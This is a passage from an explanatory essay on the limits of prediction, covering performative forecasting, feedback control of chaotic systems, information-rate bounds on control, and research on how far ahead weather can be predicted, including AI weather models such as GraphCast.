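The city can find this number without knowing the formula if it publishes each day's actual traffic as the next day's forecast. Starting from 80, it would publish 40, 60, 50, 55 and 52.5, and each forecast would be half as far from the fixed point as the one before. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the traffic was 120 − 1.5f, the fixed point would be 48, but the forecasts would move away from it. A forecast of 50 would be followed by 45, then 52.5, then about 41. A forecaster who knew the formula could still announce 48 and be right.

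Economists had doubted that public forecasts could be accurate when people react to them. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that if a forecaster can predict an event correctly in private and knows how people react to forecasts, a correct public forecast also exists under two fairly mild conditions. The predicted quantity must stay within a fixed range, and the outcome must change without jumps as the forecast changes.

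The bridge example shows why. Suppose the bridge can carry at most 100 cars a minute. Traffic can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so traffic minus forecast is at least zero at the first and at most zero at the second. If this difference changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, it must be zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

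The box with two lights has no such point because its response jumps from one light to the other when the prediction changes from "red" to "green", with nothing in between. Allowing probabilities can make a self-consistent forecast possible, but that forecast may be uninformative. For example, if a contrary person who hears that they will vote with probability p then votes with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct but no more informative than a coin toss.

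Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the previous model helped to create. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty for errors is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. For the bridge, with squared error as the penalty, this means that traffic must change by less than one car when the forecast changes by one car.

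A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but it may not be the best one to use, because another model might produce data that are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* showed that the stable model and the best model are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model in use.

Later work has relaxed the continuity requirement. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proved that forecasts can always be accurate in an averaged sense, however they affect events. Suppose the box flashes green whenever the announced probability of green is below 50%, and red otherwise. A forecaster can announce 49.9% or 50.1% at random. Over many rounds the average announcement is 50% and the light is green half the time, so the forecasts are accurate on average. They are also absurd, because anyone who knows the box's rule and hears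 "49.9%" can be sure that it will flash green. Perdomo accepts that accurate forecasts of this general kind are often undesirable.

Several different forecasts of the same event can also be self-consistent. If customers hear that their bank has a 2% chance of failing, they may leave their money in it, and the chance may then be 2%. If they hear 95%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make that figure correct too. Both forecasts would be well calibrated, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank more likely to survive.

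Scoring can reward a forecast that is not self-consistent. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.5f when the forecast is f. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who announces 100% raises the chance of failure to 80% and expects a score of 0.20, which is better because lower scores are better. The earlier proof that honesty minimises the penalty depends on the announcement not changing p. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring announcement as close as desired to a self-consistent one, for yes-or-no questions on which the forecast has limited influence.

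## The view that agents need to steer more than to predict

Some people accept the limits on prediction described so far but think they do little to restrict what an advanced agent could achieve. An agent usually wants a forecast as a means to some other goal, and it can often reach that goal without one. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't say where their hand will be in ten seconds, but they can keep the broom up by watching which way it leans and moving their hand under it. Engineers call this feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting its course.

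### Pinball with flippers

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued for this view in a reply to Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), which calculates that nobody can predict a ball's path between three disks for more than 12 bounces. Gwern objected that the essay never connects the ball's path to the player's skill or derives a limit on the score. Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion about skill if the calculation had given 120 bounces instead of 12, so the number does little to support that conclusion.

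On a real machine, the player has flippers, small bats at the bottom of the table. Experts catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and sends the ball back to the flippers. They don't need to know how the ball would bounce around the chaotic parts of the table, because they keep it away from those parts. Gwern claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. That may be true only of some machines, but the bounce calculation doesn't rule it out.

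Gwern claimed that an agent can succeed without long-range forecasts by avoiding the chaotic parts of a system, correcting errors before they grow, or changing the system so that the chaos no longer matters. Heninger and Johnson had already granted much of this. Heninger's essay describes how professional pinball players trap the ball and use the ramps. AI Impacts accepted that a machine could beat people at pinball through faster reactions, and that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or choose which chaotic pattern occurs. It also suggested that any intelligent planner will tend to make the world less chaotic, because that makes planning easier.

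The remaining disagreement is about Heninger's claim that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern is right to reject this claim, because the ramp strategy works consistently and only requires the player to predict one shot at a time. Heninger's simplified game excludes that strategy because it has no flippers between the disks, so the player cannot affect the ball after launching it. The calculation is a good guide to how well an agent can do when it can act only once.

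Gwern's third and strongest claim is that someone who needed a high score by any means could get one without predicting the ball's path. They could drag the ball around with a magnet, open the back of the machine and change its settings, or replace the scoreboard.

He also made a weaker argument, that a system extremely sensitive in some places must be extremely insensitive in others, so an agent can steer toward the insensitive places. Heninger's table is a counterexample, because every bounce between the disks multiplies an error by at least five, wherever the ball strikes. Real pinball machines have insensitive places because their designers built ramps and flippers.

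### Holding a chaotic system in place

Agents cannot always avoid chaos, and physicists once doubted that anyone could control a system that was already chaotic. The mathematician John von Neumann had hoped that meteorologists would predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable parts. In 1988 the physicist Freeman Dyson objected that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that carefully chosen small pushes can control a chaotic system.

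Their method uses unstable periodic orbits, of which a chaotic system typically has infinitely many. Each is a pattern of motion that would repeat for ever if the system followed it exactly, but the slightest error grows and carries the system away from it.

1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of these orbits in the record, and choose the most useful one. This does not require knowing the system's equations.
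2. Measure how quickly errors grow near that orbit, and how the orbit moves when one adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system happens to wander close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting by just enough to push the system back towards the orbit, and repeat this whenever it starts to drift.

The rule used earlier, which squares a number and subtracts 1.9, turns −0.966 into −0.966, so the number would stay there for ever if nothing disturbed it. But any small deviation from −0.966 almost doubles at each step and changes sign. If the current number is 0.01 too high, the next will be about 0.019 too low. A controller who can adjust the 1.9 slightly can prevent this by subtracting 1.8807 for one step, which leaves the next number only 0.0001 too high. The corrections after that are tiny. The controller can hold the number at −0.966 for as long as they like, even though a forecaster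 who only watches cannot predict it beyond a few dozen steps.

The controller may have to wait a long time before starting. If they can change the 1.9 by at most 0.02, they have to wait until the number comes within about 0.01 of the target, which typically takes a few hundred steps. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait, and it agreed well with simulations of a standard two-variable system, the Hénon map, from 128 random starting points. By their formula, a controller limited to nudges a tenth as large has to wait about 15 times as long. Random noise can also knock the system off its orbit, and it then wanders chaotically until the controller catches it again.

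Chaos can even help the controller. If a system has settled into a stable cycle, a small nudge changes the cycle only slightly. A chaotic system has many different orbits, so a controller can pick the best one and later switch to another without rebuilding the system.

Later in 1990, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method on a real object, a metal ribbon that becomes stiffer or softer as the magnetic field around it changes. In an oscillating field, the ribbon swayed chaotically. By making small adjustments to the field, they made the ribbon repeat its motion every cycle or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will. Other groups soon used related methods on lasers, electronic circuits and a piece of rabbit heart. These experiments refute Dyson's general claim, but in most of them only a few variables governed the motion, so they are weak evidence that anyone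 could control the atmosphere, which has far more variables.

### How much a controller has to measure

A controller doesn't need exact knowledge, but it does need a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate for systems in which errors grow in proportion to their size. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the controller's information channel must have a capacity, in bits per step, of at least the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the factors by which errors grow at each step in the unstable directions.

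Pinball shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a controller can correct the ball's course before every bounce, and each bounce then multiplies any remaining error by five.

1. The controller knows the ball's position to within an interval of width w.
2. It receives one of M possible messages. At best, these divide the interval into M equal parts and identify the part that contains the ball.
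3. The controller steers as if the ball were in the middle of that part. Its remaining uncertainty has width w/M.
4. The bounce stretches this to 5w/M.

The uncertainty stops growing only if M is at least 5. Choosing among five messages takes log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3 bits per bounce.

| Bits per bounce | Possible messages | Uncertainty multiplied by | 1 mm becomes, after 20 bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
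| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 87 mm |
| 2.32 | 5 | 1 | 1 mm |
| 3 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.00008 mm |

A player who launches the ball once and wants to foresee 1,000 bounces needs about 2,300 bits of information at the start. The initial error would have to be about 10⁶⁹⁹ times smaller than the error the player can tolerate at the end, which is physically impossible. A controller who can touch the ball at every bounce needs the same total, but gets it 2.3 bits at a time from ordinary measurements. Chaos magnifies deviations that were once too small to measure, and the controller only has to detect and correct them before they grow too large. To keep the ball within a millimetre of its intended path, it has to correct the course to within 0.2 millimetres before each bounce.

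A better model of the system reduces how much a controller must measure, but only up to a point. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies controllers that don't know the growth factor exactly. The data rate they need depends on both how uncertain they are about the system and how unstable it is. More intelligence could remove the part due to uncertainty by working out the growth factor, but even a controller with a perfect model of the pinball table needs 2.3 bits per bounce.

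Unreliable measurements cause a different problem. Suppose one message in a hundred is lost at random. The probability of losing five in a row is one in ten billion, but an error grows 3,125-fold in that time. Longer runs are rarer but let the error grow further. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a broad class of noisy channels, the probability of a large error can fall no faster than a power of its size. The controller may therefore keep the system close to its target almost all the time and still be unable to rule out a very large deviation.

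The theorem also applies to systems like the chaotic ribbon, but only close to an equilibrium, where *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* gives the same minimum rate. Bringing such a system under control from any starting point is a fundamentally different problem.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a related limit that covers any dynamical system. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they compare a controller that measures the system with one that does not. Each bit of information that the first controller gathers lets it reduce the uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than the second can.

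But acting without observing a system can be very effective. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without anyone measuring its position. The Russian physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained a more surprising case in 1951. A 20-centimetre rod with a weight on top normally falls over, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its lower end up and down by a centimetre either way, more than about 32 times a second. The motor needs no sensor, because the shaking makes the upright position stable. Small errors no longer grow, so the minimum data rate is zero. This is the simplest form of Gwern's third claim, that an agent that can redesign a system may not need to predict it or even watch it.

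### Short forecasts in place of long ones

Planners face a similar choice between foresight and correction. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled it in a 2021 paper, *Prediction*. In every period, a decision-maker chooses the level of something, such as a firm's output. The ideal level keeps changing, and new forecasts of all its future values arrive each period. The loss in each period is

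½ (chosen level − ideal level)² + ½ α (change from the previous level)²,

where α measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the cost of a change grows with its square, one large change costs more than several small ones. A long-range forecast is useful because it lets the decision-maker start adjusting early.

The best choice is a weighted average of the current level and the expected ideal levels in all future periods, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each further period. If α is 1 and the decision-maker values each period 5% less than the one before, the formula in the 2018 version of *Prediction* gives the coming period's ideal level a weight of 39%, the next period's 14%, and the ideal level four periods after that only 0.3%. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, that last weight rises to just 0.9%.

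If adjusting costs nothing, short-range forecasts can completely replace long-range ones, because the distant future eventually becomes the near future. Millner and Heyen found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy even if adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. They concluded that poor long-range forecasts are not in themselves a reason to invest in better ones.

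Some decisions do need long-range forecasts. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary published by the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops two months into the season if the weather turns out badly. The model also leaves out ruinous mistakes. Its decision-maker takes a loss from a bad choice and continues, while a real firm might go bankrupt. The results therefore apply to flexible decisions where mistakes are survivable.

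### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

Skilful steering can make an outcome predictable even to people who cannot predict how the agent will bring it about. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers were much weaker players. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* points out that if they could have predicted its exact moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. They could not foresee its moves without a machine's help, but they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

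Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, people are less confident about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions but more confident about the final outcome.

An observer can predict the champion's result because they know how the champion chooses moves. Being unsure about the moves is not enough to produce this confidence. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who chooses at random among moves that look reasonable. An observer may find this player's next move just as hard to guess as a champion's, but has no reason to expect the moves to turn out surprisingly well.

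Chess ratings quantify this confidence. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the game points on average, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. With the 800-point gap, an observer who can't predict any of the moves could still forecast the winner with an expected Brier score of about 0.01, ignoring draws.

To predict the outcome this way, an observer has to know what the agent wants and that it is stronger than its opponents. The game must also leave room for skill, which tic-tac-toe does not. Even at chess, a champion who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent club player. Outside games, the agent's goal may be the hardest of these to know.

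In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Ideal predictors with the same information and starting assumptions will make the same forecast, but ideal steerers may pursue opposite goals. Vingean uncertainty follows from this division. An observer who knows what outcome a capable agent is steering towards can predict that outcome without knowing which actions the agent will take to reach it.

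Steering still depends on some prediction. Ott and colleagues' method requires knowing how fast errors grow near the orbit and what a nudge will do, but only to forecast the next step, given a particular action. It doesn't require forecasting what the system would have done a thousand steps later if left alone, and the limits from chaos apply mainly to such long-range forecasts.

### Where steering fails

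An agent can correct only what it can still influence. AI Impacts notes that to control the weather, someone would have to adjust their inputs every day as new uncertainties grew. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), an agent can control a chaotic system only if it can supply signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the Lyapunov time.

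Human brains may not meet these conditions. In the chaotic parts of a brain, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. If the chaos amplifies disturbances from individual atoms, a controller would have to make atomic-scale corrections inside the skull. If the random motion of atoms averages out before it affects the firing of neurons, the important disturbances come from the person's surroundings, which someone else might be able to control. AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a human brain is impossible. This seems right, but few manipulators need complete control. A con artist needs only a signature, and can keep adjusting the story until the victim signs or ends the conversation.

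The corrections also have to arrive in time. On Heninger's table, each bounce of delay multiplies the required precision by five, so a controller that reacts ten bounces late must measure almost ten million times more precisely than one that reacts at once. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that change as fast as laboratory equipment can respond. Its controller calculates each nudge one or more cycles before applying it, so it needs a slightly longer forecast. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and a landing lasts about seven, so spacecraft engineers put the controller on the lander itself.

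Control also requires enough force of the right kind. Fusion researchers use magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, away from the walls of a reactor. In 2022 a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center let a neural network adjust the magnets of an experimental reactor 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in the shapes the team had chosen. It did not control the turbulence inside, but the team did not need it to. An agent trying to control each swirl of plasma would have needed far more sensors and magnets.

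Opponents make steering harder because they can make corrections too, or randomise their choices. They also have an advantage when they only want to disrupt something. Suppose a controller is trying to keep a ball near a target, and each bounce multiplies the ball's distance from the target by five. After every bounce, an opponent can shift the ball by one millimetre. The first shift becomes five millimetres at the next bounce, so the controller must be able to correct by at least five millimetres each time. Otherwise, the opponent can eventually drive the ball as far away as they like by always pushing it away from the target. In an unstable system, a weak opponent with a simple strategy can therefore defeat a much more intelligent controller that cannot make large enough corrections.

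Some actions cannot be corrected once they have begun. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* notes that a controller without feedback cannot compensate for disturbances as they arise. An agent can sometimes get feedback beforehand by rehearsing, as engineers do when they test a rocket engine on the ground, but a rehearsal is only useful if it resembles the real event. If an agent has one attempt at something unlike anything it has tried before, and cannot intervene after it starts, its success depends on prediction, and chaos limits the agent just as it limits Heninger's player after the launch.

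## How close weather forecasts are to their limit

Forecasters have compared their predictions with the actual weather every day for decades, so weather is the best-measured test of whether better inference has a physical limit. The answer depends largely on how very small errors in the starting state grow. If they grow like errors on the pinball table, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Meteorologists have long suspected that these errors grow faster than that, and fast enough to put a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

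### How small errors spread upwards

*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposes that no observer could distinguish some deterministic fluids from systems with no determined future. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a tiny error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and shrinking the error could not lengthen that time.

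This can happen in the atmosphere because small motions change faster than large ones. An error in the position of a cloud soon spoils the forecast of the storm around it, and later that of the whole weather system. With values chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, Lorenz's model could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

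Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain why the total is finite. The time an error takes to spread from motions of one size to motions twice as large is roughly proportional to

1/√(k³E),

where k is the number of waves in a given distance, so that small motions have a large k, and E is the density of kinetic energy at that k. Lorenz assumed that E falls off as k^(−5/3). The time is then proportional to k^(−2/3), so each step takes only 63% as long as the step above it.

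If errors take five days to spread from features 5,000 km across to features 10,000 km across, the step below that takes 3.1 days, the one below that takes 2.0, and so on. However many steps there are, they add up to about 13.5 days.

| Errors begin in features of about | Days until they spoil the 10,000 km pattern | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 km | 10.1 | |
| 160 km | 12.7 | 2.5 days |
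| 20 km | 13.3 | 15 hours |
| 2.5 km | 13.5 | 4 hours |

The result depends on how steeply the energy falls off. If E fell as k^(−3), every step would take equally long and the total time would have no limit. The real atmosphere follows this steep rule for motions larger than about 400 km and the shallower one below that, so Lorenz's assumption suits small motions better than large ones. When Leung and colleagues simulated a fluid with the steep rule, the steps still became shorter, but only by about 15% each time. Friction also matters because it smooths out the smallest eddies. A forecaster who could resolve those eddies would face ordinary error growth again, but Leung and colleagues call this practically impossible.

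### An estimate of two weeks

In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, using the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They treated the model as perfect and measured how quickly its forecasts drifted apart. For each of six starting dates, they ran ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as forecasters' present uncertainty, then ten more with differences a tenth as large. Forecasts in the first set became as different from one another as random weather states after 10–12 days, and those in the second after 14–15 days.

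In one of these nearly perfect forecasts, made 15 days ahead, the model predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. Northern Europe actually had a severe cold spell, and American temperatures were close to normal.

The growth of the errors closely fitted the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its greatest possible size. The term αε is ordinary exponential growth, and the factor 1 − ε makes the growth level off. The constant β stands for error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep feeding into the larger weather. If β were zero, halving a small error would also halve its rate of growth, and a forecaster could always buy more time. Since β is above zero, even an error of almost nothing starts growing at the rate β. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ into the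 equation, it predicted hardly any more time than their tenfold reduction had.

They estimated that cutting current errors in the starting conditions by 20% would add one day of useful forecast, cutting them by half would add two, and cutting them by 90% would add up to five. At the time, forecasts were useful to about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. A forecast counts as useful if the predicted and actual departures from normal in the large-scale pressure pattern have a correlation of at least 0.6. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz judged that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, which is roughly what happened.

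The limit is much shorter for small weather features. Zhang and colleagues put it at under three days for features smaller than 200 km and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km. The limit applies to the weather at a particular moment, and forecasters can predict some large-scale and slowly changing conditions further ahead.

These figures all come from a model of the atmosphere, so their accuracy depends on how well the model handles tiny errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models might change the two-week estimate. They expect finer models to contain more small-scale instabilities, which could make two weeks slightly optimistic.

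### Hindcasts that stay skilful for a month

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. For the record of actual weather, they used ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the weather everywhere. For each starting time in 2020, they used gradient descent to search for a better starting state.

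1. Run GraphCast for two days from the state in ERA5.
2. Compare the result with ERA5 at every six-hour step and add up the squared errors.
3. Calculate how a slight change in each number of the starting state would affect that total, and shift all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

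They did this for 732 starting times, none of them in GraphCast's training data. The adjusted starting states cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for at least 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that meteorologists think such starting states contain.

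These results are hindcasts, reconstructions made with knowledge of the outcome, because the search at step 2 used the weather that GraphCast was supposed to predict. A forecaster would also gain little by reusing the adjustments. When Vonich and Hakim averaged them and added the average to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to one starting time. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem.

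They do claim to have proved that some starting states let a model follow the real atmosphere for a month. They argue that this counts against the two-week limit, because no such state should exist if thunderstorms scramble the large-scale weather within two weeks. They think rapid error growth at small scales may have only a weak effect on large ones.

Another possible explanation is that part of the starting state's success at day 25 comes from information about day 25 that the search wrote into it. The search could adjust roughly ten million numbers, and GraphCast is itself chaotic. The difference between two nearly identical GraphCast forecasts doubles each day, which over four weeks would multiply a tiny change more than 200 million times. That sensitivity makes forecasting hard, but it helps a search that is given the outcome, because minute changes at the start can steer the simulated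 weather weeks later. Vonich and Hakim found that searches longer than 14 days needed such fine adjustments that they had to store numbers to about 16 significant digits instead of seven. No instrument measures the atmosphere nearly that precisely.

### Correcting the weather or correcting the model

An adjusted starting state can improve GraphCast's forecast either because it is closer to the true state of the atmosphere or because the adjustment adds an error that cancels one of GraphCast's own. To find out which, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. If the adjusted states were just closer to the truth, they should have helped any good model. Four days ahead, they cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse.

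Some of the adjustment therefore seems to correct real errors. On average it strengthened the circulation that carries air up near the equator and down in the subtropics, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. Much of the rest probably compensated for GraphCast's flaws. The ratio of 21 to 62 does not measure how much of the adjustment did each, though, because Pangu-Weather received only part of it. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times and has no input for vertical wind.

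In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim instead left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast itself, again using the later weather as a guide. This improved the forecasts about as much as correcting the starting state had, and mixtures of the two corrections worked about equally well. So we can't tell from a good fit to the later weather whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

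They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. In each round, the search could keep a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise could change only GraphCast. The adjusted starting states had improved the two models' forecasts by different amounts on average, and the check narrowed that gap from 64% to 10%. GraphCast with both corrections did about as well as it had without the check. Changes to the model had apparently replaced the errors in the starting state that helped only GraphCast.

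This is a promising way to find better starting states, but the two models agree partly because the search kept only changes that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Both models were also trained on ERA5 and may share its errors. A fairer test would run a physics-based model that wasn't used in the search from the same starting states. Even if its forecasts improved, the starting states would still have been found in hindsight, because the Pangu-Weather check also used the later weather.

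### Weather models without a butterfly effect

Meteorologists often call the rapid spread of tiny errors to larger scales the butterfly effect. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce it, and that its results wrongly imply that better measurement could extend forecasts without limit. Three years later, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, also by Selz and Craig, compared six AI models, including GraphCast, with a physics-based German model called ICON. Each model was started from states that differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty in initial conditions.

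In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast's errors did grow rapidly at first, but the new errors were numerical noise unrelated to rainfall. In two other models, the rapid growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. By the measure Selz and Craig used, ICON had a limit of 12–13 days, Pangu-Weather and Aurora had none, and GraphCast's limit of about 15 days came from the noise.

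Selz and Craig blame the training data. Even the best reconstruction of past weather differs from the truth by about a thousand times as much as the disturbances they tested, so a network trained on it has no examples of what such a tiny difference does. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but their reason is that these reconstructions, called reanalyses, omit small, fast motions and that the networks usually learn from snapshots hours apart.

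They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design that learned from all the variables at the shortest interval showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The training data came straight from the equations, without observational error, so imperfect reconstruction cannot explain the missing butterfly effect in this case.

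Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grow rapidly and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is harder to interpret, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds a small error.

Neural networks can also learn to run the weather backwards. One trained by Hassanzadeh and colleagues could usefully reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with predicting it up to 9.1 days ahead. The equations of physics cannot be run backwards in practice, because reversing friction makes the smallest irregularities grow uncontrollably. The network can do it because its training data contain so little small-scale motion.

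AI models learn the average effect of thunderstorms on the larger weather without simulating the thunderstorms, whose errors would otherwise spread. This may account for some of their accuracy, but it also makes them unreliable for measuring the limit. If shrinking the starting error can extend an AI model's forecasts indefinitely, that is weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts are somewhat better evidence, because they followed real weather, which included thunderstorms. But the search for starting conditions used knowledge of the later weather, so it may have compensated for the thunderstorms' effects. The two-week estimate remains better supported for now, mainly because physics-based models with quite different grids and designs give roughly the same estimate.

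The missing butterfly effect hardly matters for everyday forecasting. Selz and Craig found that errors grow similarly in all the models, AI and physics-based, after about two days, and that errors as large as today's grow at this slower rate from the start. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a compatible conclusion from simulations of two winter storms, in which large-scale errors dominated from the beginning. Today's forecasts fail mostly because forecasters misjudge large features, which they could in principle measure better.

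### How much came from inference and how much from data

AI has improved forecasts within the two-week limit. Google DeepMind (2026) published results in *Nature* for a model that forecasts the track, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which the company equates to about a decade of progress. That fits the historical pace reported by Zhang and colleagues, who found that hurricane-track forecasts had been gaining almost a day per decade. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones for forecasts from a few hours to about a month ahead, using much less computing power. AI models can still do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes unlike anything in their training data.

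Most of this gain came from better inference. AI models and their physics-based rivals generally begin from the same kind of starting state, which forecasters produce by combining observations with a physics-based model. The extra day did not require measuring the storm more closely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting starting errors by a fifth would add about a day to forecasts of ordinary mid-latitude weather.

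The networks still had to learn from about forty years of reanalysis data, which exist only because weather services spent those decades launching balloons and satellites and building physics-based models. Beucler and colleagues write that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for such models. Better observations, better models and faster computers all contributed to the earlier progress from seven days of useful forecasts to ten, but Zhang and colleagues don't separate their contributions.

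Better inference alone may do little to improve forecasts of large-scale weather outside the tropics. Zhang and colleagues simulated forecasts with present-day starting errors and a model that was perfect by design. These forecasts stayed useful for only about ten days, roughly as long as real forecasts already did. By this estimate, forecasts could stay useful for up to five more days, but nearly all of that gain depends on knowing the starting state better. Better inference evidently had more room to improve hurricane forecasts.

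But a more intelligent agent might also work out a better starting state from the observations that already exist. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which forecasters have to fill by inference. Beucler and colleagues describe AI systems that help with this, and others that forecast directly from raw observations. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments suggest how much better starting states could improve forecasts, but they found those adjustments by using data on how the weather later developed. Nobody knows how much of this correction an agent could find using only the observations available at the time.

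### Experiments that could locate the limit

We cannot yet tell from the record of real forecasts whether the limit is two weeks. In Selz and Craig's runs with the ICON model, reducing the starting error extended the forecast range at a steady rate until the error was about a tenth of its present size. Reductions beyond that point added less. The next several improvements would therefore extend forecasts by almost the same amount whether or not the atmosphere has a fixed limit.

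Researchers could test whether month-long hindcasts are evidence of how far ahead weather can be predicted. They could run a detailed physics-based model twice from starting states that differ by a disturbance too small to measure, so that the two runs have unrelated weather after about two weeks. They could then train a GraphCast-like network on coarse output from the same model and search, as Vonich and Hakim did, for starting states that reproduce each run. If the network could reproduce both runs for a month, it would be reproducing weather that nobody could have foreseen, and the 33-day result would be little evidence about the limit. If it could reproduce both runs for only two weeks but the real atmosphere for a month, the real atmosphere would probably be more predictable than the physics-based model.

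A direct measurement of the limit would have to use only information available before each forecast. Forecasters could use denser observations and better inference to estimate starting states with several levels of error, then record how long each set of forecasts stayed useful. If each halving of the error still added the same number of days when the error was well below a tenth of today's level, Lorenz's limit would be further off than two weeks, or absent. If the gains shrank towards zero, the forecast length at which they levelled off would be the limit for any agent that watches the weather without influencing it.

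## How close forecasts of human affairs are to their limit

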